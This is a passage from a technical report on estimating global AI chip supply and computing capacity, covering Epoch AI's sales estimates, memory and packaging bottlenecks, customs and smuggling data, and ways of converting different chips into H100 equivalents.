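It puts the margin at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would cost Google $10,000 at the low end and $14,300 at the high end, so uncertainty about the margin alone can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%. Epoch AI's central price for the TPU v7, released in November 2025, is $12,000, while one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000.

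The mix of models matters even more. At Epoch AI's prices, $12 billion would buy 4.4 million v5e chips or 1 million v7 chips. The v5e has about a fifth of the H100's rated speed and the v7 has about 2.3 times that speed, so the same money buys 0.9 million or 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates the mix from release dates, industry reports and conversations with people who know the TPU programme. It gets its intervals by drawing thousands of random combinations of all the uncertain inputs.

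AMD sells its AI chips openly but reports their revenue together with that of its ordinary server processors. The company said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, including over $1 billion in the second quarter, and Epoch AI estimates the other quarters from those two figures. Its estimate for the second quarter of 2025 ranges from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, so the revenue is as uncertain as the prices.

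### What went wrong with Amazon

Amazon designs its Trainium chips for its own data centres and does not report what it spends on them. When Epoch AI first published its data in January 2026, it estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. In a note in the data, Epoch AI wrote that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. On 5 February Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

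The estimate started from two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and company statements suggested that together they held about a million chips. Epoch AI then had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at these sites, and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. Its later calculation uses 70–85% and 60–90% respectively, and gives a total of 1.9 million Trainium2 chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

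If the site counts are right, Amazon's disclosure means that the two sites held almost three quarters of all Trainium2 chips, compared with less than 60% using the midpoints of both ranges. The satellite evidence may therefore have been sound, and the guesses about chips elsewhere too high. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number, although Amazon's word "landed" could mean either delivered or running.

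The mistake had a modest effect on the world total. A Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's rated speed, so the 1.1 million surplus chips came to roughly 740,000 H100e, or 5% of the total Epoch AI published at the time. The same percentage error in the Nvidia count would have changed the total by more than a quarter.

### The Chinese makers

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' figures, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025. It has no revenue model to check them against and warns users not to take its intervals too literally.

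Cambricon is much smaller but publishes its unit sales, which totalled 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, in its annual report. Epoch AI calculates how many were Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's data centre chip, by subtracting the small chips the company sells for other devices. The small chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, which Epoch AI divides by an estimated 13,901 units to get about 471 yuan each. At the same price, their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan corresponds to 7,204 chips, leaving 110,232 Siyuan 590s.

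The price of the small chips is uncertain because Epoch AI estimates their number in 2024 by subtracting one year's production from the same year's sales. But correcting for them removes only 6% of the total, so even a large error would have little effect. Dividing data centre revenue by the number of chips left gives about $8,500 per Siyuan 590, close to the lowest market prices reported that year. This is probably the most accurate unit count for any maker, but it is among the least important because Cambricon's 2025 chips, at about a quarter of an H100 each, add fewer than 30,000 H100e.

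### Customs records

Sales accounts give little information about where chips end up. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a second set of estimates, the AI Chip Imports explorer, which uses customs records from around the world and adds chips that countries make for themselves. The explorer's main result, reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, is that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These shares are by location, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre counts towards Malaysia even if a Chinese company rents it.

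Customs officers record the value of goods at the border, so a mistake in dividing Nvidia's revenue among its chips does not affect their records. But converting the value of a server shipment into computing power, measured in H100e, again requires assumptions about which chips the servers contain and what they cost. National shares also do not determine the world total, because doubling every country's figure would leave the shares unchanged.

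Customs records can still help check parts of the sales data. Epoch AI's sales estimates to the end of 2025 include about 360,000 H100e of chips that Nvidia designed for China, 710,000 from Huawei and 35,000 from Cambricon. These total 1.1 million H100e, or between 5% and 6% of a world total of 20 million. The share based on customs records is nearly twice as high.

Smuggling could explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and adding these raises China's share to about 9%. This agrees only loosely with the import data, because those data run into 2026 and China also bought unrestricted chips before the export rules took effect in late 2022. But the sales data alone clearly give too low a figure for China.

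Two countries record each legal shipment, so a mismatch between their customs records can also reveal smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $35,000 per GPU, a typical public price for an H100 server, the missing $3.2 billion would correspond to about 90,000 chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate of 450,000 chips smuggled into China by all routes over the same two years, about five times as many. A mismatch can have innocent causes, such as different rules for recording goods in transit, so on its own it is only suggestive evidence.

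Smuggling doesn't change the world total, because Nvidia booked the revenue when it sold the chips to their first buyer. Smuggled chips are therefore already counted, but under the wrong country.

### Totals and growth

Epoch AI first published its world total on 8 January 2026, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e and calculated that the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, excluding the rest of the data centre. The current figure for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e, more than 10 million of which were sold that year. At least part of the increase comes from covering a longer period, because Nvidia's accounts in the first version ended in October 2025.

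Sales data for 2026 are still incomplete. If sales grew 2.5-fold over the year, in line with the recent trend, they would exceed 25 million H100e and bring the total to at least 45 million by the end of December.

The growth rate of 2.5× a year is also a revision. In January, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported growth of 3.3× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. The lower figure comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), published in October. The two rates differ mainly because the January trend began in 2022 and included the rush to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release, while the October trend begins in 2024.

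The quarterly data show how unusual that rush was. The January figures for the last quarter of 2022 add up to about 91,000 H100e. A year later the quarterly total was 534,000, almost six times as much, and sales of the H100 alone had risen 13-fold. If sales grow 6× in one year and 2.5× in each of the next two, they grow 37.5× overall, an average of 3.3× a year. The two published rates can therefore both fit the same sales history.

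A change in coverage probably raised the older growth rate. Epoch AI's data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024, and in the January version these makers accounted for a quarter of the total for the first three months of that year. Their absence from the 2023 data makes growth between 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. Starting the trend in 2024 avoids this problem.

It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI finds some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a pause between chip generations, as Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

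Over three years, growth of 3.3× a year multiplies quarterly sales by 36, while growth of 2.5× a year multiplies them by 16. The lower rate is the better starting point for a projection from 2026, because using the higher one means assuming that surges like the one in 2023 will keep recurring.

Both rates describe new sales, although headlines often applied the January figure to the total stock. *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* (Emberson, 2026) quotes the original explanation that the trend was fitted to quarterly sales volumes. When sales growth slows, growth of the stock slows later. Suppose annual sales are 1, 6, 15, 37.5 and 94 units. Sales growth falls from 6× to about 2.5× a year after the second year, but the accumulated total grows by 3.1× in the third year, 2.7× in the fourth and 2.6× in the fifth. The 2.6× matches the past year's growth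 in computing capacity given in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026).

### The TPU jump of 2026

A single maker's shipments can differ greatly from the trend. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that shipments by Broadcom, Google's supplier, rose 65% to about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in its third financial quarter, which ended on 2 August 2026. That is about a fifth of the computing power that all six makers sold in the whole of 2025. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments doubled over the quarter, whereas steady growth of 2.5× a year would have raised it by 26%.

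These figures put the average TPU at 2.5 H100e, up from about 2.1 a quarter earlier. The v7 is worth only 2.3, so some of the chips must have been faster than the v7. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* supports this, reporting that Broadcom began production shipments of a newer model, the TPU 8i, during the quarter. The size of the increase is still an estimate based on assumed prices and an assumed mix of models, and the mix is hardest to know in a quarter when a new model arrives.

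### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI believes that makers outside the six it counts hold less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this partly on industry estimates and partly on the absence of news about large sales. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel planned to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. Even if Intel had sold that many, they would have added only about 1% to the world total, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi stock. The count also excludes Microsoft's Maia, chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and graphics cards for gaming.

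The total also omits some chips from the six makers. Epoch AI has no estimate for Trainium3, which Amazon launched in December 2025, and its Nvidia data begin in 2022. On the other hand, the total still includes the small share of chips that their owners have since scrapped.

The small makers may grow. CRN reports that Broadcom also started shipping chips to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. This complicates the estimate for Google too, because Epoch AI calculates Google's spending from its share of Broadcom's revenue. That share was about 90% in 2025, and HSBC expected it to fall to 78% in 2026. If that forecast is right, using the 2025 share for 2026 would overestimate both Google's spending and its number of TPUs by about 15%.

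## Projecting output from memory and packaging capacity

Sales accounts cover only chips that designers have already sold. To estimate how many they could sell over the next year or two, analysts look at three inputs that few companies make and whose supply takes a long time to expand.

Processor wafers are discs of silicon, 300 millimetres across, that a factory cuts into dies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers. TSMC also provides the advanced packaging, CoWoS, which mounts the dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the dies and the stacks. The HBM comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

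Every chip needs all three inputs, so the scarcest one sets the limit:

**chip output = packaging yield × the least of:**

- processor wafers × working dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip
- packaging wafers × chips per packaging wafer
- gigabytes of HBM ÷ gigabytes per chip

Packaging yield is the share of finished packages that work. A failed package also wastes its processor and memory, so a low yield reduces all three limits equally.

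### A worked ceiling for 2025

Epoch AI's supply-chain model estimates how much of each input the world produced in 2025. It measures HBM in dollars, as a $35 billion market, so converting that to gigabytes requires a price. The model estimates that an H200's parts cost $3,480. If memory made up 60% of that, the average share for 2025, each of the chip's 141 gigabytes cost about $15. At that price, $35 billion would buy 2.33 billion gigabytes.

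TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, but industry reports put it at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a month at the end of 2025. If capacity grew steadily between the midpoints of these ranges, it would total about 645,000 wafers for 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of processor wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by an estimated price per wafer and adding an allowance for other manufacturers. This gives 2.4 million wafers of the class that Blackwell chips use.

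Each Blackwell chip contains two dies. Suppose a packaging wafer holds 16 chips, a processor wafer yields 42 working dies, and 90% of packages work. The inputs would then allow the following numbers of chips.

| Input | Supply in 2025 | Limit if all chips are B200s (192 GB) | Limit if all chips are B300s (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 2.4 million | 45 million | 45 million |
| Packaging wafers | 645,000 | 9.3 million | 9.3 million |
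| HBM | 2.33 billion GB | 10.9 million | 7.3 million |

Switching production from B200s to B300s would shift the limit on output from packaging to memory, even if the supply of both stayed the same.

Switching from B200s to B300s would mean fewer chips. Both have about 2.3 times the H100's rated 8-bit speed, so the total would fall from 21 million to 17 million H100e. But each chip could serve more users. The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example needs 1.3 gigabytes of cache per conversation, so a B200 has room for about 94 conversations and a B300 for about 168. The fewer B300s could therefore hold about 40% more conversations in total.

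Designers actually sold just over 10 million H100e in 2025. Much of the year's memory went into chips that offer less computing power per gigabyte. The H200 uses 141 gigabytes for each H100e, compared with about 85 for the B200. Some of the memory was also still in unfinished or unsold chips at the end of the year.

### What limited production in 2025

In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. A later version of its model puts these shares at 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for processor wafers. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory, not processor wafers, limited production.

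Epoch AI multiplies the chip sales estimates by the parts each chip needs, with an allowance for failures. Because a factory packages a chip about eight weeks before its sale, it assigns two thirds of each quarter's packaging and memory to the quarter before. It also adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, then divides the totals by world supply.

The quarterly figures show that packaging ran short before memory did. The four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, but only 84% in the fourth, after TSMC expanded it. Over the year to the end of 2025, their share of HBM rose from 64% to 97%.

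These percentages do not all measure scarcity in the same way. For packaging, Epoch AI divides by capacity, so 99% means that TSMC had almost nothing to spare. For HBM, it divides by the makers' revenue, which includes only memory that was sold, so AI chips could take 97% even during a glut. The evidence of an HBM shortage is that the makers had sold out. The figure for processor wafers is low because phone and computer makers used most of them, so it does not show that any were spare. AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding those customers, but they could gain little more HBM that way because they already had most of it.

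The 97% also includes memory that Nvidia had bought but not yet put into chips. Under the model's middle assumptions, Nvidia added about $1 billion of this unused memory to its stock in the last quarter of 2025, or 9% of that quarter's HBM market. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual figures, which other analysts' estimates support. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated that the same four designers took 95% of HBM by value in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 90%.

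Memory also became a larger part of the cost of a chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 52% of the four designers' component spending in the first quarter of 2024 and 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Uncertainty about memory prices alone gives ranges of 48–56% and 60–67%, which do not overlap. The ranges overlap if every component's cost is at its least favourable extreme, but that combination is unlikely. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15% over the same period, and the share for processor dies stayed at 13–14%.

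Total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Memory accounted for almost two thirds of the increase, partly because newer chips carry more of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that the B300 has more than twice the memory of the H200.

The growth of 2025 will be hard to repeat. The four designers' spending on HBM rose 2.6-fold, but the HBM market grew only 1.9-fold. The difference came from their larger share of the market, which grew partly because US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers. The designers already use 90% or more of the supply, so their share cannot grow much further. From 2026 on, they need memory makers to produce more or their chips to use less memory per unit of computing power.

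### The memory shortage of 2026

SK hynix had sold nearly all its 2026 output by October 2025 and expected HBM supply to remain tight in 2027 (The Korea Times, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*, 2025). Micron told investors in December 2025 that it had agreed on prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM. It forecast that the HBM market would grow about 40% a year, to around $100 billion in 2028.

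By the autumn of 2026 both companies expected the shortage to last longer. SK hynix's revenue from July to September was more than four times that of a year earlier, and its operating margin was 80%. The company now expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Micron's quarterly revenue rose almost fivefold, and Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) attributes Micron's gross margin of 87% to higher prices.

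Customers have responded by signing multi-year contracts. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) covers SK hynix's October results call and describes the company's agreements. *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026) gives the details Micron presented to investors a month earlier.

| | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 14 customers, usually for five years | 26 agreements worth about $150 billion |
| Output covered | Over half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | Customers have committed to over 75% of 2027 output |
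| Guarantees | Deposits | $32 billion, mostly in cash |
| Outlook | Shortage through 2030 | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 |

The agreements cover ordinary memory and storage as well as HBM, so they cannot be used to determine how many AI chips the makers can supply. SK hynix also said that its HBM and its DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM stacks, were "effectively sold out" through 2029, counting deals still under negotiation.

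Customers were asking SK hynix for more than twice what it could supply. Requests can exceed actual demand in a shortage, because a buyer may ask several makers for the same memory. Deposits are better evidence of demand. Micron's customers are contractually obliged to pay even if they do not take the memory, and their financial commitments grew from the $22 billion that S&P Global (2026) reported in June to $32 billion in September.

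The makers are expanding, but slowly. SK hynix plans to bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026 and open the first plant at its new Yongin site in 2027. Micron expects a new HBM assembly plant in Singapore to add supply from 2027 (*Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). Micron's new wafer plants will add more meaningful supply only in 2028 (Futurum Group, *Micron Q3 FY 2026*).

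Both companies are also moving to HBM4, the successor to the HBM3E in the B300. SK hynix expects to ship more HBM4 than HBM3E in the last quarter of 2026. But it warned that adding factories won't necessarily increase memory output, because HBM is becoming harder to make.

SK hynix plans to double its memory capacity over five years, according to *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026). That is about 15% a year for all types of memory, far below the 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power of new AI chips. HBM can grow faster by taking capacity from other products. But even if HBM volume grew 40% a year, sustaining 2.5-fold growth in computing power would require cutting memory per H100e by 44% each year.

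Rising prices also make dollar figures a poor measure of how much memory is sold. Micron's forecast implies an HBM market of about $50 billion in 2026. If prices rose 50% that year, $50 billion would buy slightly less memory than $35 billion did in 2025. The same price rise would lift memory's share of component costs from 63% to about 72%, even if the chips stayed the same. Forecasters therefore need an estimate in gigabytes, which memory makers rarely publish.

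### Making the memory go further

Chip designers can respond to a memory shortage by putting less memory in each chip. Nvidia has reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix for more HBM4 in stacks of eight dies instead of twelve for its Vera Rubin platform (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). SK hynix said some customers were choosing lower stacks to build more accelerators from a limited supply.

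A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks of twelve dies each. With eight dies per stack, it would have 192 gigabytes, and the same number of memory dies would supply 50% more chips. A stack's bandwidth depends on the width and speed of its connection to the processor, so using fewer dies per stack wouldn't necessarily reduce it, but each chip would have room for fewer conversations or a smaller model.

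For the following chip, Rubin Ultra, Nvidia originally announced up to one terabyte of memory. 권 relays a report by The Information that the company had tested samples with 192 and 256 gigabytes. Nvidia has not settled the design, but a forecaster who divided the HBM supply by one terabyte would get about a fifth as many chips as one who used 192 gigabytes. Some chips, such as Groq's, use no HBM, so the HBM supply does not limit their output.

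Memory makers can also switch production between HBM and ordinary DRAM, because the two compete for the same factory capacity. In 2025 SK hynix said that prioritizing HBM was restricting the supply of ordinary memory. Ordinary memory has since become more profitable than HBM, though *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* (박, 2026) reports that higher HBM prices for 2027 should narrow the gap. Future HBM output therefore depends partly on which product is more profitable, and can't be projected from the number of factories alone.

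### Yields and stockpiles

Factories can raise output without expanding by improving their yield, the share of what they make that works. SK hynix's HBM4 yields were above plan in October 2026, and the company raised its target, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. For advanced processor dies, Epoch AI gives typical yields of 50–85%, so a process at the top of that range gets 1.7 times as many working dies from a wafer as one at the bottom. Outsiders can rarely observe yields.

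Stockpiling makes a year's chip production differ from its sales. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. At $15 per gigabyte, they contained about $1.5 billion of HBM, or 4% of that year's HBM market. A forecast based on components would count these chips in 2025, even though they would be sold later or not at all.

Export rules can leave chips unsold. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s in 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000–700,000 chips by dividing by the estimated cost of making one. Independent reports gave the same range. This agreement is a useful check on the model's component costs, which outsiders must otherwise infer from analysts' estimates.

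### When the bottleneck moves

Memory may not stay the scarcest input. Packaging was still short in 2026, although *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026) cites a TrendForce projection that the gap between supply and demand would narrow from about 20% to 10% during the year. If designers put less memory in each chip, they need more packages for the same amount of HBM, so easing the memory shortage can worsen the packaging shortage.

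Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027 and advanced processor wafers to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which has a smaller output than the 5-nanometre class. In 2025 the four designers used about 380,000 3- and 5-nanometre-class wafers, 10% of the total. The same number would have been 27% of that year's 3-nanometre supply. If they relied on 3-nanometre wafers alone, AI chip designers would have to outbid far more of TSMC's other customers, including Apple, to keep growing.

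Electricity limits the number of chips that can run, but not the number that factories can make. SK hynix's finance chief expects the power capacity that large cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027. If it exactly doubled, new equipment would have to raise the fleet's average computing power per watt by a quarter for computing power in service to grow 2.5-fold. Without that improvement, some of the chips that the memory supply allows would sit unused until more electricity was available.

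## Adding unlike chips together on paper specifications

### Counting by arithmetic

Sales accounts and supply-chain models both produce counts of particular chips, such as B300s and TPUs. To add these counts together, analysts need a common unit, which they usually derive from specification sheets.

To convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), Epoch AI divides the number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it believes the major developers now use them widely for both training and inference.

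The word "dense" excludes the "sparse" speed that Nvidia often lists first on its specification sheets. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and the sparse speed assumes that they do. For the H100 it is 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice the dense speed. Few large models have zeros in the required pattern, so the sparse speed is rarely relevant. Dividing a new chip's sparse speed by the H100's dense speed counts each new chip twice.

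Halving the sparse figure does not always give the dense speed. The GB200 and GB300 are versions of the B200 and B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72, with slightly higher rated speeds. Nvidia lists the same sparse 4-bit speed for both racks, 1,440 quadrillion operations per second. Epoch AI's inference model uses dense speeds of 720 quadrillion for the GB200 rack and 1,080 quadrillion for the GB300 rack, so halving is correct for the GB200 but understates the GB300's speed by a third.

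### When number formats disagree

US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits. On most chips, halving the bits doubles the speed, so the choice of format hardly affects the score.

The GB300 is an exception. Each chip performs 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, three times its 8-bit speed of about 5,000 trillion. Its TPP is therefore 60,000 at 4 bits but 40,000 at 8 bits. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so comparing the chips in their fastest formats makes the GB300 look even stronger.

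| Basis of comparison | H100s per GB300 | 1.5 million GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 2.5 | 3.8 million |
| Highest TPP | 3.8 | 5.7 million |
| Operations in each chip's fastest format | 7.6 | 11.4 million |

Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025. Switching the measure from 8-bit operations to the highest total processing performance (TPP) would raise the estimate of the world's stock by 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or almost a tenth of the total.

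The choice also affects estimates of performance per dollar. Using TPP, Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar rose about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It puts the GB300 at 2.33 times the performance per dollar of a $26,000 H100, and the GB200 at 1.76 times. If the GB300 and GB200 both had a TPP of 40,000, these ratios would imply prices of $28,000 for the GB300 and $37,000 for the older, less capable GB200. With a TPP of 60,000, the GB300's price would be a more plausible $42,000, so Epoch AI probably used its 4-bit score. At $42,000, a GB300 would give a company working in 8 bits about 12% less arithmetic per dollar than a $37,000 GB200.

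### Counting by bandwidth

The same method works for memory bandwidth. Dividing a chip's bandwidth by the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second gives its bandwidth equivalent, the number of H100s that could read as much data per second. The table uses the bandwidths in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* for the H100, H200 and B200, and Google's and Nvidia's announced specifications for the TPU v7 and Rubin.

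| Chip | 8-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.43 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| TPU v7 | 4,614 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 22 | 8.8 | 6.6 |

For the B200, B300 and TPU v7, the arithmetic and bandwidth scores differ by only about 6%. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic but has 43% more bandwidth. Rubin's arithmetic score is higher than its bandwidth score, so a fleet that moves from Blackwell to Rubin will grow faster in H100e than in bandwidth.

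Bandwidth equivalents leave out memory capacity. The H200 uses the same processor die as the H100, but Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that it produces up to 1.9 times as much output on Llama 70B, more than its extra bandwidth alone would allow. The H200 also has 76% more memory, which leaves room for larger batches. After loading the 70-gigabyte model used earlier, an H100 has 10 gigabytes free for conversations and an H200 has 71.

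### The world's memory bandwidth

In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped so far had a combined memory bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes per second, and that the total was growing about 4.1× a year. To test the result, Epoch AI varied which version of each chip it assumed customers had bought. That gave a 90% interval of 68 to 75 million for the total and 4.0× to 4.5× for the growth rate.

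A total memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second equals that of 21 million H100s. This is close to Epoch AI's total of 20 million H100 equivalents, which is based on arithmetic performance. The totals are close because most of the chips sold have similar ratings relative to an H100 on both measures.

The main difficulty in the calculation is that Nvidia reports the H100 and H200 together. Epoch AI assumes that the H200's share of these sales followed an S-curve:

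**H200 share = final share ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))**

Here t₀ is the date when the H200's share reached half its final level, and k sets the speed of the change. Epoch AI draws thousands of random combinations of the date, the speed and the final share, and gives more weight to those that fit six pieces of evidence. Four are estimates of the H200's share in successive quarters, based mainly on reports by TrendForce. The other two are total production of about 2 million H200s, and total sales of 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025.

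TrendForce described the H200's share in words such as "limited", and Epoch AI turned these descriptions into percentages. The percentages can be checked against the sales in the third column below, which are implied by Epoch AI's estimates of spending on the two chips.

| Quarter | H200 share | H100s and H200s sold | H200s | Average bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2024 | 5% | 650,000 | 33,000 | 3.4 |
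| Jul–Sep 2024 | 25% | 800,000 | 200,000 | 3.7 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 55% | 680,000 | 370,000 | 4.1 |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 85% | 330,000 | 280,000 | 4.6 |

Nvidia sold about 380,000 more H100s and H200s during the rest of 2025. If nearly all were H200s, the total is 1.2 to 1.3 million. That fits well with the 2 million made, since Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold at the end of the year.

The split matters a lot for some quarters. Between the spring of 2024 and early 2025, the average bandwidth of these chips rose by a third while their value in H100e stayed the same. But the world total of 70 million would have been only about 3% lower if Epoch AI had treated every H200 as an H100.

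The H200 therefore explains little of why bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic capacity, which grew 3.4× a year according to Epoch AI's inference model. The two trends may differ partly because they cover different periods and chips. Comparing the 4.1× growth in bandwidth with the later estimate of 2.5× a year for new computing capacity would also be misleading, because that estimate leaves out the surge of 2023.

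The total covers only HBM, so it leaves out chips that use other kinds of memory. A current Groq chip, for example, can read its on-chip memory at 150 terabytes per second, as fast as 45 H100s. Counting it as 45 H100s would also be misleading, because each Groq chip holds so little data that a large model needs hundreds of them.

### The Inference Performance Index

Arithmetic and bandwidth each describe one part of a chip. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced an index that combines arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. The reason for the index, according to Bogaart and colleagues, is that inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s does.

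The Inference Performance Index estimates how much work a chip can do when it serves a fixed set of agentic workloads, in which a model carries out long tasks. The estimate depends on concurrency (the number of requests per chip that the system handles at once), output speed (tokens per second per request) and throughput (tokens per second per chip). Throughput equals concurrency multiplied by output speed, but adding requests slows each one down, so a chip's score depends on how fast its users need their answers.

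The Index measures capacity in units of one GB300. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), it rates a GB300 at about 25 times the capacity of an H100 and about 1.9 times that of a B300 in a server of eight. Dividing 25 by 1.9 makes the B300 equivalent to about 13 H100s.

| Chip | H100s by 8-bit arithmetic | H100s by the Index | Index score, in GB300s |
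|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| B300 in a server of eight | 2.3 | 13 | 0.53 |
| GB300 in a rack of 72 | 2.5 | 25 | 1 |

A simplified calculation, separate from the Index, shows how most of a 25-fold gap can arise when one chip has only 2.5 times the arithmetic and 2.4 times the bandwidth of the other. The open model Kimi K2.6 has 500 gigabytes of weights at 4 bits, and a conversation of 128,000 tokens adds about 4.5 gigabytes of KV cache. Suppose each user must receive at least 35 tokens per second.

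Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. The weights leave 140 gigabytes free, enough for 31 conversations, or about four per chip. Eight B300s have far more memory, so bandwidth becomes the limit. They can read 1,830 gigabytes in the 29 milliseconds available for each token, which covers the weights and about 300 conversations, or 37 per chip.

In a rack of 72 GB300s, all the chips can share one copy of the weights. Each chip reads 7 gigabytes of weights per token, compared with 63 in a server of eight, and uses the rest of its bandwidth for caches. The rack can serve about 3,560 conversations. That is 49 per chip, almost 13 times as many as an H100 can serve. The calculation leaves out prefill and the time chips spend exchanging data. Nexithon attributes the rack's advantage over the eight-chip server to its larger group of connected chips.

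The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between two companies. One million H100s can do twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as 200,000 GB300s. But by the Index, the H100s are equivalent to only 40,000 GB300s for agentic inference, so the smaller fleet has five times the capacity for that work.

### Why inference capacity grew faster

Li combined the Index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. Agentic inference capacity per unit of 8-bit computing capacity therefore rose 77%.

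The 77% increase came mainly from newer chips making up a growing part of the stock. A GB300 has ten times the agentic capacity of an H100 per 8-bit operation (25 ÷ 2.5). If these were the only two chips, raising the GB300's share of total arithmetic from 20% to 44% would produce the whole increase. The real stock contains many other chips, but the example shows that a moderate change in the mix can have a large effect.

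Nexithon also partly credits serving software. Software affects how much a fleet can serve, but a calculation from chip sales and chip scores is weak evidence of how much software improved during the year.

This kind of growth need not continue at the same rate. Once GB300s and similar chips make up most of the stock, replacing the remaining H100s adds less and less, and further gains per operation must come from better chips. A forecaster who extends the 4.6× for several years assumes that each new generation will improve on the last by as much as the GB300 improved on the H100.

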